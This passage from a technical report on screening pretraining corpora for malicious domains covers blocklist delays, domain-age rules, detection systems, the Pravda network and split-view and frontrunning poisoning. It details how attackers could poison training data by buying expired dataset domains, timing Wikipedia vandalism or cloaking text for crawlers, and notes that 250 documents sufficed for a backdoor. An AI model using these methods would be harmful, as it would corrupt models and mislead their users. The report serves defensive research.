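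These shares have errors in both directions. Some related domains may be harmless, since a shared pattern isn't proof of abuse. But any campaign with no listed domain is missing from the analysis, so the true coverage could well be lower than the table shows.

Interisle estimates that criminals bought about 16.8 million generic domains in 2025, or 20 per cent of all new ones. This is a projection, unlike the 10 per cent figure, which is a count. Interisle assumes that the number of listed domains will reach 10.1 million by the end of 2026, and adds two unlisted domains for every three listed, a ratio from ICANN's research on batches. However, Interisle also quotes that research as finding 80 per cent more domains, or four for every five listed, which would raise the estimate to about 18.2 million.

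Deniz and colleagues use a system that looks for new domains on servers that have recently hosted malicious ones. They report that it finds about 19,000 new malicious domains a day, over five times as many as VirusTotal flags, and often days or weeks before popular blocklists list them. These figures depend on the accuracy of their own classifier, whose precision they put at 99.7 per cent. There is less data on scams aimed at programmers, but when Chen and colleagues audited language models, they found scam sites that were missing from both of their starting lists.

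### What a web crawl picks up

Many malicious domains never enter a training corpus because they go offline before a crawler arrives. If a crawler visits each site it knows at one random moment every 30 days, a phishing page online for 21 hours has about a 3 per cent chance of being visited, and a scam site online for 15 days has a 50 per cent chance. The real chances are lower because the crawler must first find a link to the site, and phishing links mostly arrive by email or text message.

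Lim and colleagues looked up 1,000 attacker-registered domains in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. The archive had no pages for 72.3 per cent of them, error pages for 14.8 per cent and malicious content for 12.9 per cent. Common Crawl chooses pages differently, so its share of domains with malicious content could be quite different. But if a training crawl captured malicious pages from even 1 per cent of the domains Interisle counted for 2025, that would be about 85,000 domains.

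A malicious site is more likely to stay online if nobody lists it, and a site that stays online for months has more time to collect links. A crawl snapshot therefore probably contains a higher share of late-listed and unlisted domains than a phishing feed does. If so, a filter's recall on fresh phishing addresses overstates its recall on the corpus. Scam documentation may be an extreme case, since the Solana operation was still running nine months after the theft, far longer than a typical phishing page.

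Takedown doesn't help once a crawler has saved the page, and it can make filtering harder. Suppose a crawler fetches a scam page on 10 August. A threat feed lists the domain on 20 August, the registrar suspends it on 1 September, and the feed then drops the entry. A builder who filters the snapshot in August might do so before the domain is listed, and one who uses the current feed in December would miss the page because the entry is gone. Only a copy of the feed saved between the listing and the removal contains the entry.

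A browser has to judge a page before the user types in a password, but a dataset builder can let a snapshot wait while the lists catch up. The builder can also measure how long that takes if dated copies of the lists are available. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025), a comparison of free threat lists, used the Toulouse malware list partly because it has an archive of past versions. For each captured page on a listed domain, a builder can compare the fetch date with the date the domain was added to the list. This shows how many matches a filter run on the day of the crawl would have missed, but it doesn't account for domains that were never listed.

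### The Pravda network

Threat feeds also omit domains whose content causes none of the harms the feeds cover. The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian news sites, is the best-known example among sites that may be trying to influence language models. VIGINUM, the French agency that investigates foreign interference online, described 193 of the network's sites in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. The sites publish almost no original reporting and mostly repost material from Russian state media and Telegram channels in many languages. The network kept adding sites for more countries after VIGINUM exposed it.

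The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated in February 2025 that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites were awkward to use and had few readers, so the group suggested that the operators might be writing for the crawlers that supply search engines and language models, a practice it called "LLM grooming". The group inferred this from how the sites look and how much they publish, which would also fit a cheap, badly run propaganda project.

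In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network, which it estimated had about 150 domains. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about a third of 450 answers and rejected it in nearly half. In 56 answers they linked directly to Pravda articles.

*LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found much less disinformation than NewsGuard's audit did. The four chatbots it tested repeated disinformation in 5 per cent of answers and cited Pravda sites in 8 per cent, often with a warning that the source was unreliable. The citations appeared mainly on subjects that better sources had hardly covered, so the researchers attribute them to gaps in the available information rather than to successful manipulation. The two audits aren't directly comparable, because some of NewsGuard's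 prompts were leading questions or requests from someone who wanted to spread the claim. Both audits tested chatbots that newer models have since replaced.

Neither audit shows that the articles changed a model during training. A link in an answer suggests that the article came from a live web search, as in the Solana case, and filtering the corpus would not affect that. An answer without a link is harder to trace, because the network copies claims that state media also publish elsewhere. As with scam addresses, the 250 documents that were enough for a backdoor are a poor guide to how many articles it would take to change a model's answers, because most political claims compete with a lot of other coverage. But on a subject that hardly anyone else writes about, a few hundred copied articles could make up most of the training text.

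A builder who wants to exclude the Pravda network has to get its domain names from disinformation researchers, because phishing and malware feeds have no category for propaganda. Many of the newer editions are subdomains of news-pravda.com, so one list entry for that domain covers them. The older editions have their own domains, and each needs a separate entry, as does any new domain the operators register.

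## Catching malicious domains that were not yet listed

A corpus builder can wait weeks or months for malicious domains to be added to blocklists before training, whereas a browser has to decide immediately whether to open a page. To catch domains that are never added, the builder has to distrust young domains in general or look for malicious sites directly.

### Holding back recent pages

Under delayed inclusion, a page enters the corpus only if it passes another check a set time after its capture. A similar delay has been proposed for Wikipedia, which regularly releases copies of its articles. Someone who can predict when the copying program will reach an article can vandalise it a few minutes earlier, and the false text stays in the copy even after volunteers repair the live page. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) suggests freezing the text and giving editors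 time to review recent changes before releasing the copy. Editors of the English Wikipedia took 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism, so a safe wait would be much longer.

On the open web, blocklist maintainers do the reviewing, and they can take days or months to list a malicious domain. Holding back new pages until then delays only a small part of a large corpus. FineWeb combined 96 crawl snapshots, so holding back the newest would have postponed about 1 per cent of them. But the delayed material is all recent, such as news and documentation for new software, and older snapshots can't replace it. A builder who needs it can include recent pages from sites with a long clean record and hold back the rest.

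Re-screening applies the same idea to older snapshots by comparing their URLs with today's lists and removing pages whose domains were added since the last check. It needs only the URLs, so repeating it takes little compute, and a final run is most useful just before training. A team that starts from somebody else's filtered corpus can also do this if the corpus still includes the URLs. Re-screening can also restore pages, because maintainers withdraw some listings as mistakes, often months later.

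### Keeping the history of a list

Feeds that delete entries for dead sites work well for browsers, because a shorter list downloads faster and an old entry would block the site of an honest person who later bought the domain. A corpus builder still needs the deleted entries to filter old snapshots.

A dataset builder can save dated copies of each blocklist, daily if the licence allows it. A program can then compare the copies and record the first and last day each entry appeared, so the builder can judge a page by whether its domain was listed when the crawler fetched it.

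Suppose a feed listed a domain from 20 August to 5 September. A filter should remove a page fetched on 25 August, and probably one fetched on 10 August too, because feeds often list domains after they have turned malicious. How far back to filter depends on who owned the domain. If a scammer registered it on 1 August, everything published there since then is the scammer's and should be removed. If someone hacked an established site, removing pages from the few weeks before the listing is more sensible than discarding years of legitimate pages.

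A page fetched after 5 September is harder to judge, because the dates don't show why the entry disappeared. The owner may have cleaned the site, the maintainer may have corrected an error, or the scam may have been offline for a day when the feed checked it. If the page still contains the scam text from an earlier capture, the builder should ignore the deletion.

### How much waiting helps

A simple model shows what a builder can expect from waiting. Suppose that a share q of malicious domains never reaches a list, and that the others reach one after a delay averaging m days. If the delays follow an exponential distribution, the share still unlisted w days after capture is about

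q + (1 − q)e^(−w/m).

With q = 0.2 and m = 10, every domain is unlisted on day 0 and about 24 per cent are on day 30. After that the share barely moves, because it can't fall below 20 per cent however long the builder waits. These inputs are illustrative, as are the others in this table, which keeps q at 0.2 throughout:

| Days after capture | Unlisted, mean delay 10 days | Unlisted, mean delay 50 days | Unlisted, mean delay 50 days but very uneven |
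|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 49% | 85% | 56% |
| 30 | 24% | 64% | 49% |
| 60 | 20% | 44% | 42% |
| 90 | 20% | 33% | 36% |
| 180 | 20% | 22% | 26% |

In the last column, half of the domains that eventually reach a list do so after an average of 2 days and the other half after an average of 98. This is probably more realistic than an exponential distribution, which assumes that a domain that has gone unlisted for three months is as likely to be listed tomorrow as one that went live today. In practice, victims stop reporting a site once the attack is over.

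The delays between registration and listing that Lim and colleagues measured have this uneven shape. An exponential distribution with their mean of 206.4 days would have a median of 143 days, but the actual median was 16.3. The first weeks of waiting therefore bring most of the benefit, but enough domains are listed late to justify re-screening for years.

The model also assumes that each domain went live close to the time of capture. If the domains in the first column had instead been online for 10 days at capture, a filter run that day would catch about half of them, and two in five of those it missed would never be listed. Waiting for lists to update helps less with pages that have already passed one check.

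Another assumption is that the builder keeps every entry. If a feed deletes entries after an average of d days, and these times are also exponential, the share of malicious domains on its current version is

(1 − q) · d/(d − m) · (e^(−w/d) − e^(−w/m)).

With d = 30 and the other inputs as before, the current feed's coverage peaks at about 46 per cent of the domains, around day 16. By day 90 it covers 6 per cent, whereas a saved history would cover nearly 80 per cent. A builder who waits three months and then downloads only the latest feed would therefore catch far fewer domains than one who filtered after two weeks.

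How many predicted domains are confirmed as malicious depends heavily on the list used to check them. Deniz and colleagues followed 1,000 domains that their prediction system, MANTIS, had classed as malicious. At least five scanners on VirusTotal flagged 47.7 per cent of them at first and 70.3 per cent after two months. No scanner had flagged 17.7 per cent. In a separate test, Google Safe Browsing listed around 18 per cent on the first day and a further 12 per cent over the next two months.

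Some of these domains may not have been malicious, since the researchers had not confirmed every prediction. But the researchers were the first to submit 621 of the 1,000 to VirusTotal, so the scanners would presumably have found those domains later without the submissions.

By comparing fetch dates with listing dates, a builder can tell when further waiting brings few new matches, but can't estimate q. For pages written to poison a model, q is probably close to 1, because the people who compile phishing and malware feeds don't look for such pages.

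### Domain-age rules

A domain-age rule excludes or holds back pages whose registered domain was younger than a set age when the page was captured. It requires no evidence that the domain is malicious, so it can catch sites that no list will ever include.

Mashood and Nabeel measured how old attackers' own domains were when VirusTotal first recorded them. At those ages, excluding domains less than a week old would catch about 30 per cent of these malicious domains, a 60-day limit 50 per cent and a 403-day limit 90 per cent. An age limit would probably catch a smaller share in a crawl, because crawlers often reach a domain later, when it is more likely to pass. Of the domains that MANTIS detected, 75.8 per cent were less than a month old and 96.1 per cent less than a year old, but MANTIS searches for newly hosted domains, so its sample favours young ones.

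A 90-day rule would also hold back many honest new sites. Sommese, Akiwate and colleagues (2024) counted 16.3 million newly registered domains under generic top-level domains between November 2023 and January 2024 in *DarkDNS*. Applied at the end of that period, the rule would have held back every page on them. If criminals had bought a fifth of these names, the share Interisle estimates for 2025, the rule would have held back four honest domains for each criminal one. The honest domains might include the site of a new company or a local campaign, or the only documentation for a new programming tool.

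Nobody has published a false positive rate for such a rule on a web crawl. In the scans by Çolhak and colleagues, even a five-year limit would have affected at most 8.5 per cent of the harmless pages with a known registration date. A crawl may well contain a larger share of young sites than that sample.

The builder can reduce the loss by releasing held pages once their domain has passed the age limit without being listed. But the rule then only makes young domains wait longer, and scams that are never listed still get through. Letting fewer of them through requires excluding the held pages permanently or testing them another way.

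Applying the rule also requires registration dates. Lim and colleagues obtained them for 62.4 per cent of their phishing domains from WHOIS and RDAP, the public registration lookup systems. Other records, including certificate logs and archived registry files, raised this to 76.3 per cent. Sommese and colleagues, who looked up new domains almost immediately, succeeded for about 97 per cent. The two samples differ, but dates are clearly easier to record at the time of the crawl than to reconstruct years later. If a domain has no date, its age should be treated as unknown rather than assumed to be old.

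Certificate logs are a free alternative to individual lookups. A site needs a certificate before a browser will open a secure connection to it, and issuers publish new certificates in public logs. Sommese and colleagues watched these logs for unfamiliar names and found 42 per cent of new domains before they appeared in the registries' daily files. They found half of these within 45 minutes of registration. The team publishes a live feed of new domains found this way, which a builder could save as a record of when each name first appeared.

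RefinedWeb and FineWeb did not use domain age in their URL filters. It is probably best to use age to trigger extra checks, and to exclude a domain for its age only if it is very new and shows no other sign of being genuine.

### Predicting malicious domains from shared hosting

MANTIS is designed to identify an attacker's domain as soon as the domain has a server, before it has any content. MANTIS relies on attackers reusing their servers. In a sample of ordinary domains, 0.2 per cent were malicious, compared with 6.3 per cent of domains near IP addresses that had hosted malicious sites the same day.

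The system starts each day with about 3,000 newly flagged domains that attackers seem to have registered themselves. It looks them up in passive DNS, a commercial record of which names have pointed to which IP addresses, and finds up to 200 other recent domains at each address. It then builds a graph connecting domains, addresses and networks. A graph neural network trained on the labelled domains scores the others, using each domain's own features and those of its neighbours in the graph.

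The features include the wording of the domain name, how long and how often people have been looking the domain up, how many name servers it has, and whether it runs its own. Name servers are the machines that tell browsers where to find a domain. Deniz and colleagues suggest adding certificates as a feature.

A shared IP address alone is weak evidence that a domain is malicious. Models that used only the graph wrongly flagged between 12.8 and 21.1 per cent of harmless domains. Mashood and Nabeel found that eight of the ten IP addresses with the most malicious domains belonged to Cloudflare, which also handles traffic for many legitimate sites. Excluding every domain at those addresses would remove the legitimate sites too.

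With all its features, MANTIS caught 86.9 per cent of malicious domains at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and 95.6 per cent at 0.5 per cent. The malicious domains in these tests were those that at least five VirusTotal scanners had flagged, so the results show how well MANTIS predicts what existing detectors will flag. Its recall on domains that no detector ever flags is unknown.

Precision depends on how common malicious domains are in the data being checked. At the stricter setting, about 98 per cent of flags would be correct if 6.3 per cent of the domains were malicious, but only about 64 per cent would be correct in a general sample with 0.2 per cent malicious. The researchers checked 1,000 predictions and found 12 mistakes, but they examined by hand only sites that were online, had content and lacked other strong evidence against them. They counted the rest as correct.

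A second version can classify a single domain that was not in the training graph, which is closer to what a corpus builder needs. It detected 94 to 97 per cent of domains from four malicious sources and wrongly flagged 0.4 to 0.9 per cent of popular sites. If it wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of the 33.1 million registered domains in the August 2026 crawl, that would be about 165,000 domains.

MANTIS detected domains registered in the past month an average of three days and 17 hours after they first appeared in passive DNS, compared with more than eight days for VirusTotal. A corpus builder who can wait a month gains little from this lead. The domains that VirusTotal never flags matter more, but none of those among the 1,000 domains the researchers followed appeared in the Wayback Machine. If other crawlers also miss them, few would enter a corpus.

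Deniz and colleagues did not test the system on a training corpus. It doesn't work well on hacked sites or pages on free hosting platforms. Its precision starts to drop noticeably after two weeks without retraining, so a current model is unreliable on an old snapshot. The team publishes its code and daily blocklists. The simplest use for a corpus builder is to save those lists with the others and count a match as one piece of evidence that the domain is malicious.

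### Searching for scam sites

Some scam sites attract visitors through search engines, and crawlers can easily find these sites too. *LOKI* (Paudel and Stringhini, 2025) describes a system that looks for them by predicting which searches will return the most scams. In the paper's example, 6 of 20 results for "Double my bitcoin quickly" were scam sites, compared with 2 of 20 for "safe ways to buy bitcoins".

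The researchers began with 1,663 known scam sites and used a Google advertising tool to suggest related searches. This produced about 1.5 million queries, or 1.2 million after they removed those that named a brand. Running them all would have been expensive, so they trained a small language model to estimate from a query's wording what share of its results would be scams. They trained it to imitate a second model that was also given descriptions of the results.

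To test whether the model worked on unfamiliar types of scam, the researchers left one type out of the training data at a time. Scams made up 12 to 30 per cent of the results for the model's best queries, depending on the type. The share was 10 to 24 per cent with the best simple rules for choosing queries, such as preferring ones with little competition among advertisers.

Paudel and Stringhini then took the 20 highest-scoring queries in each of 49 business categories and ran them on Google, Bing, Baidu and Naver. The searches returned 271,161 websites, and a separate classifier labelled 52,493 of them (19.3 per cent) as scams. This classifier uses 103 features, including the domain's age, popularity and registrar, and whether the page links to reviews or social media.

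In tests on labelled sites, the classifier had a precision of 98.3 per cent and a recall of 96.5 per cent. Paudel and Stringhini give no false positive rate, but if both figures refer to the scam sites, it would be about 0.3 per cent, given the size of the test data. The classifier may wrongly flag small honest sites more often, because all the harmless examples came from well-reviewed businesses on Trustpilot. The recall of the whole system is unknown, since nobody knows how many scam sites exist.

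Outside evidence only partly supports the 52,493 labels. ScamAdviser, which scores how trustworthy websites are, gave about 38 per cent of the labelled sites at least 85 out of 100, a threshold that earlier researchers had used to select legitimate sites. Of the 5,540 sites with a Trustpilot rating, 61 per cent were rated "Poor" and 12 per cent "Excellent". Paudel and Stringhini rightly point out that such ratings can be out of date and that scammers can manipulate them, but the true error rate remains unknown. A builder should review a sample by hand before using the labels to exclude sites.

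The LOKI paper does not apply its method to a training corpus, and its categories cover things like shops, investments and pets, not programming documentation. A corpus builder could adapt the method by starting from known scam APIs and generating the questions a programmer might ask, such as how to buy tokens on Pump.fun from a script. The classifier would need new features, because a lack of customer reviews is not much of a warning sign on a page of code.

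The builder could also run these queries on a search index of the corpus. This would return only pages about to be used for training, and it could find the scammers' copies on GitHub and Medium as well as on their own domains. This is untested, but it would avoid LOKI's main limitation, which is that it can find only what the search engines have indexed.

### Attackers who age their domains

An attacker can get past an age rule by leaving a new domain unused for long enough. Deniz and colleagues describe attackers imitating Apple who registered map-findmy.app on 2 October 2022 and used it in an attack on 13 November, 42 days later, so a 30-day rule would have let it through.

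Ageing also weakens the other methods. MANTIS tends to miss malicious domains with a long hosting history and many lookups, and LOKI's classifier uses a domain's age as one of its features. A builder who combines all three methods will still tend to miss old malicious domains.

The registration fee covers the first year, so an attacker can wait out a minimum domain age of less than a year at little extra cost. A minimum of slightly more than a year would force the attacker to pay to renew every domain, and bulk buyers rarely renew. That could deter someone who uses hundreds of thousands of cheap domains, but it would hardly deter someone who wants to poison a model and can publish 250 documents on a handful of domains.

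The age of a site's content may be a better measure. If an attacker leaves a domain unused for a year, earlier Common Crawl snapshots will have no pages from it, which a dataset builder can check in the index. However, the crawl is only a sample, so many legitimate sites also lack earlier captures. An attacker can also evade the check by publishing harmless filler during the wait, but this takes more work than just buying a domain.

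Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, give a formal account of what such rules achieve. They assume that attackers can choose when to publish but can't falsify the date on which a collector first sees the data. They then measure an attack by its earliness,

t_end − t_first + 1,

where t_end is the last day of data collection and t_first is the date of the earliest poisoned item. An age rule with a limit of 400 days doesn't prevent poisoning, but it forces an attacker using new domains to start at least 400 days before the last crawl. Unlike a limit on the number of poisoned pages, this holds however many pages the attacker can afford to publish.

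Wang and Feizi also propose training separate models on data from different periods and letting them vote. Poison published within a short time can then change only a few votes, and they prove that the result stays the same if the winning margin is large enough. They developed this defence for sorting news headlines into categories, where training another model takes little compute. A language model developer would have to repeat pretraining for each period, which is far too expensive at commercial scale. An attacker who kept publishing for years could also still influence most of the models.

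## Domains and pages that change after they were checked

A blocklist lookup, a domain age check and a malware scan only assess a site as it was on the day of the check. The owner can later rewrite the pages, sell the domain or let it expire, and a hacker can break in. Some sites also show different pages to different visitors, so a scanner and a crawler may get different text even if they visit at the same time.

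A check on a page's content is therefore reliable only if it examined the copy that the model will train on. For many well-known image datasets, nobody could be sure that the checked copy was the one used for training.

### Datasets published as lists of URLs

Some datasets contain URLs instead of content. A curator publishes a list of URLs with a label or caption for each, and anyone who wants to train on the dataset downloads the files from the original sites, often years later. Image datasets commonly work this way because distributing the images can take hundreds of terabytes and raise copyright and privacy problems.

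Whoever controls a listed site at the time of the download decides what the user receives. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, which appeared in 2023 and at the IEEE security conference in 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for attacks that exploit changes between the check and the download. They studied what would happen if someone bought expired domains from the list.

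The researchers used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets, first in May 2022 and again in August. A domain counted as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable if at least one registrar also had it for sale. They left out names held by speculators, which are often expensive and slow to buy. They then ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and calculated how much of each dataset $1,000 would buy.

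The result was between 0.02 and 0.79 per cent of the images, depending on the dataset. The table gives the revised paper's figures, which are somewhat lower.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Hashes of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | Yes |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | Yes |
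| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | No |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | Added later |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | Added later |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | Added later |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | Perceptual only |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | Added later |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | Added later |
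| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | Added later |

About $60 would have bought enough lapsed domains to control 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M (roughly 41,000) or COYO-700M (roughly 75,000). Older datasets are more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it was released an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1 per cent of its images for less than $1,000.

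Such small shares may be enough to poison a model. Carlini and colleagues altered their own copy of LAION-400M and used it to train a model that matches images with text. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, for each of ten false labels they wanted the model to learn, and it learned six of them. In a similar test, a safety filter that relied on the model classed nine of ten harmless pictures as unsafe. The results come from one trained model, so the success rates are rough.

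People were also still downloading the datasets. The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, answered every image request with an error, and identified more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They found no sign that anyone had done so. They searched for domains that had both changed owner and begun to serve different images. In Conceptual Captions 3M, for which they had the original files, one domain with more than ten images met both conditions. Its new owner was a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement.

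About 183 million images in LAION-400M had changed by August 2022. Researchers examined a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none looked malicious. That sample could easily have missed a small attack, and it does not cover later years.

All ten datasets contain images, but a text corpus that people share as a list of URLs has the same weakness.

### Hashes

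A curator can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a SHA-256 hash of each file next to its URL. The download program hashes what it receives and discards anything that doesn't match. This works even if an attacker owns the domain, because nobody knows how to make a different file with the same hash.

Harmless changes also break the hash match. Site owners resize, crop and recompress their images, or upload better versions. Of the 3.3 million original images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, and the search for abuse suggests that almost none were malicious.

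Because a perceptual hash stays nearly the same when an image only changes size or format, using one would keep most of these images. But an attacker can give a poisoned image the same perceptual hash as the original, so the hash offers little protection against deliberate changes.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets added SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains, but users have to switch it on. The LAION-400M maintainers made their hashes optional as well, because many people prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one.

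Published hashes help only if whoever downloads the data checks the files against them. PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. An auditor should also find out what the hashes cover. One LAION release had hashes of each URL and caption, which can't show whether the image has changed.

The revised paper lists three datasets that came out after its first version and still had no hashes. One of them, RefinedWeb, stores the text of each page in its public release, so the risk is presumably in the images it links to.

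Exact hashes would probably reject an even larger share of web pages than of images, because many pages contain a date, a comment count or a changing list of related articles. Hashing only the extracted text would avoid some of these mismatches, but every user would need the same version of the extraction software.

### Stored copies

Another solution is to distribute the content itself. Common Crawl does this, so later changes to a site can't alter the archived page. A builder who filters Common Crawl's files and trains on those same files avoids split-view poisoning.

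A builder can easily bring the problem back by accident, for example by downloading pages again because the archive cut them short or to obtain their images. Scanning the live site causes a similar problem, because the result applies to today's page and not to a copy captured three years ago. The builder should run content checks on the stored copy and use live scans only as evidence about the domain.

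Wikipedia also distributes stored copies, but they are vulnerable to bad edits made just before the copying program reaches an article. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning. English Wikipedia makes a copy on the 1st and 20th of each month, and its programs copy the articles in a regular order. The researchers could usually use public records to predict when a given article would be copied to within about half an hour.

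They combined these predictions with 18 months of data on how quickly volunteers undo bad edits. Without making any edits themselves, they estimated that a well-timed bad edit would end up in the copy for 6.5 per cent of articles. Nobody could poison that much of the encyclopedia, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusers, but those limits are less of an obstacle to someone targeting only a few articles.

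Of the 35 other language editions studied, 22 were easier to poison than the English edition. The estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, mainly because smaller editions are copied faster and on a more regular schedule. Training sets for these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

One defence is to copy the articles in random order. If vandalism lasts Δ hours on average and the copying takes T hours, the share of articles protected is about

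1 − Δ/T.

If Δ is 2.5 hours and T is 24 hours, that is about 90 per cent, assuming nobody restores a bad edit after a volunteer removes it.

The other defence is to delay the release, as mentioned earlier, and accept corrections only from trusted editors. Volunteers undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day, so waiting a day instead of five minutes would leave a fifth as many bad edits. Neither method helps much with rarely visited articles, or with false statements subtle enough that editors leave them.

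Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem before the paper came out. A corpus builder can get most of the benefit of a delay without any change to Wikipedia's procedure, because Wikipedia publishes its edit history. The builder can take a month-old copy and drop any text that editors have since removed as vandalism.

### When a domain changes hands

Stored copies don't protect a builder who judges pages by their domain's reputation. Suppose a charity ran a health website until 2022 and let the domain expire, and a scammer bought it in 2023. Every capture in the archive is accurate, but hospitals' links to the charity still raise the domain's centrality score, so the crawler takes many of the scammer's pages. An allowlist entry made for the domain in 2020 would also admit those pages to the corpus.

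Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and colleagues measured the same problem in other systems that rely on domain ownership (*Zombies in Alternate Realities*, 2026). One was Maven Central, a library of Java software that lets the owner of example.com publish packages under the name com.example. It checks ownership once, when someone claims the name. For 15 per cent of names, the original owner no longer controlled the domain. The figure was 24 per cent for a service that connects domains to cryptocurrency wallets and also checks ownership only once.

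Website certificates expire automatically, and only 2.7 per cent of those for newly created domains remained valid after the owner lost control of the domain. The three systems are too different to compare exactly, but the results suggest that allowlist entries should expire unless someone checks the site again.

Maven Central also matters to anyone building a code corpus. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found 214 names there that had new releases after somebody re-registered the domain. This alone doesn't show that the releases were malicious, but a builder who trusts those names because of their earlier packages should review the new releases.

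Registration dates often reveal a change of owner. When someone registers an expired domain, the registry gives it a new creation date. If the archive has pages from 2018 and the creation date is in 2023, the registration lapsed in between. The builder should then treat the domain as two separate sites, so that old allowlist and blocklist entries don't affect the new owner's pages.

A domain's creation date doesn't change if the owner sells it while it is still registered, so an old date doesn't prove continuous ownership. A new date doesn't prove a change of owner either. Carlini and colleagues found two domains that seemed to have been sold but had only lapsed temporarily and still belonged to the same owners.

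WHOIS and RDAP lookups can also give different creation dates for the same domain. *WHOIS Right?* (2024) reports that the dates disagreed for more than 10 per cent of domains at many registrars, and for nearly all domains at a few. RDAP has separate terms for a first registration, a re-registration and a transfer, whereas a WHOIS date may refer to any of these. A builder who compares dates over time should therefore take them all from one system.

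Other records can help detect a sale. *DomainHarvester* (2024) describes a system that looks for trustworthy but rarely visited domains. The system no longer treats a domain as trustworthy if its name servers change between two checks, it uses an expired certificate, or it starts or stops showing the placeholder page of an unused domain. *DomainDynamics* (2024) uses the history of the registration record, including how many registrars a domain has had and how long its records went unchanged.

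Honest owners often move to another hosting company, so excluding every domain with new name servers would remove many good sites. It is better to treat the change as a reason to compare the pages from before and after it. If a charity's health advice has been replaced by casino reviews, the site's old reputation no longer applies, even if the dataset builder has no registration record to consult.

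### Cloaking

Cloaking means showing a crawler or scanner different content from what other visitors see. *From Past to Present* (2025), a survey of malicious-URL detection, distinguishes two kinds. In server-side cloaking, the server uses details such as the visitor's IP address to decide what to send. In client-side cloaking, the page tests whether the visitor is human, for example with a pop-up or a puzzle, before it shows the real content.

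Phishing sites usually hide the scam from automated visitors. A training crawler probably receives the harmless version too, so this kind of cloaking does little direct damage to a corpus. But it keeps the domain off blocklists for longer, which protects any other malicious pages on it.

A page meant to poison a model would do the reverse, showing harmless text to people and the planted text to crawlers, so human visitors would see nothing to report. *A Whole New World* (2025) warns that websites could single out AI agents in this way. Training crawlers are even easier to recognise, because reputable ones include their name in every request.

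The best measurements concern phishing. In *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026) examined 1,300 ready-made phishing packages from 2020 to 2023. They found that 46.1 per cent blocked listed IP addresses, including those of search engines and security companies, and 24 per cent blocked visitors by the name of their internet provider, while 21.8 per cent had no evasion. The true share of packages that cloak may be higher, because the most sophisticated ones are the least likely to be collected.

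In *PhishParrot*, Nakano, Koide and Chiba (2025) tested how much the method of fetching a page affects phishing detection. In March 2025 they visited 32,487 suspicious URLs in several ways and gave the results to the same three phishing detectors. One method imitated a typical security scanner, an automated browser in a US data centre. Another used a language model to choose the browser settings, country and type of network most likely to match the attacker's intended victims.

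The best detector caught 61.9 per cent of phishing sites with the scanner's copies and 95 per cent with the adapted ones. Cloaking may not explain the whole difference, because the detector also wrongly flagged 47.6 per cent of non-phishing URLs with the scanner's copies, against 10.4 per cent with the adapted ones. It isn't clear why phishing sites that hide from scanners would cause that. Still, a clean result from one scanner in a data centre is weak evidence that a site is safe.

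A builder can look for cloaking by fetching a page twice at about the same time, once as the training crawler and once as an ordinary browser on an unrelated network, and comparing the text. Most differences will be harmless. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) reviews earlier research showing that common automation tools change what websites serve. Many pages also load their text with scripts that a simple crawler doesn't run.

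*When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026) gives an idea of how common harmless differences are. In October 2026, Zhang fetched thousands of pages with both a simple program and an automated browser. About a fifth of the pages that the simple program seemed to download successfully lacked their main content. Some were empty frames that a script was supposed to fill, and others were error messages or bot checks.

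Even when both methods obtained the main content, 17.3 per cent of the simple program's copies lacked more than a tenth of the sentences and figures in the browser's version, and 2.3 per cent lacked more than half. In a crawl of a billion pages like these, a builder who treated the loss of more than half as a sign of cloaking would flag 23 million pages, though presumably almost none of them would be cloaked.

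A passage that appears in the crawler's copy but not in the browser's is a more useful warning sign, because poisoning a corpus requires adding text and missing scripts usually remove it. Zhang measured only how much of the browser's text was missing from the simple copy, so the false positive rate of this test is unknown.

Comparing every page would also take too long. The browser took a median of 19.7 seconds per page, compared with 1.6 seconds for the simple program, so the August 2026 crawl would require more than 1,300 years of browser time. A builder could instead check a random sample, along with domains that have recently changed owner or that supply an unusual amount of text on one subject.

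PDF files can create a similar mismatch without any cloaking by the server. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) shows that the text on the page can differ from the text software extracts from the same file. Many extraction programs were vulnerable, and the defences it tested were only partly effective. A hash can't detect this mismatch because the file never changes. For PDFs from unknown sources, the builder can convert a sample of pages to images, run text recognition on them and compare the results with the extracted text.

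### Government guidance on web-scale data

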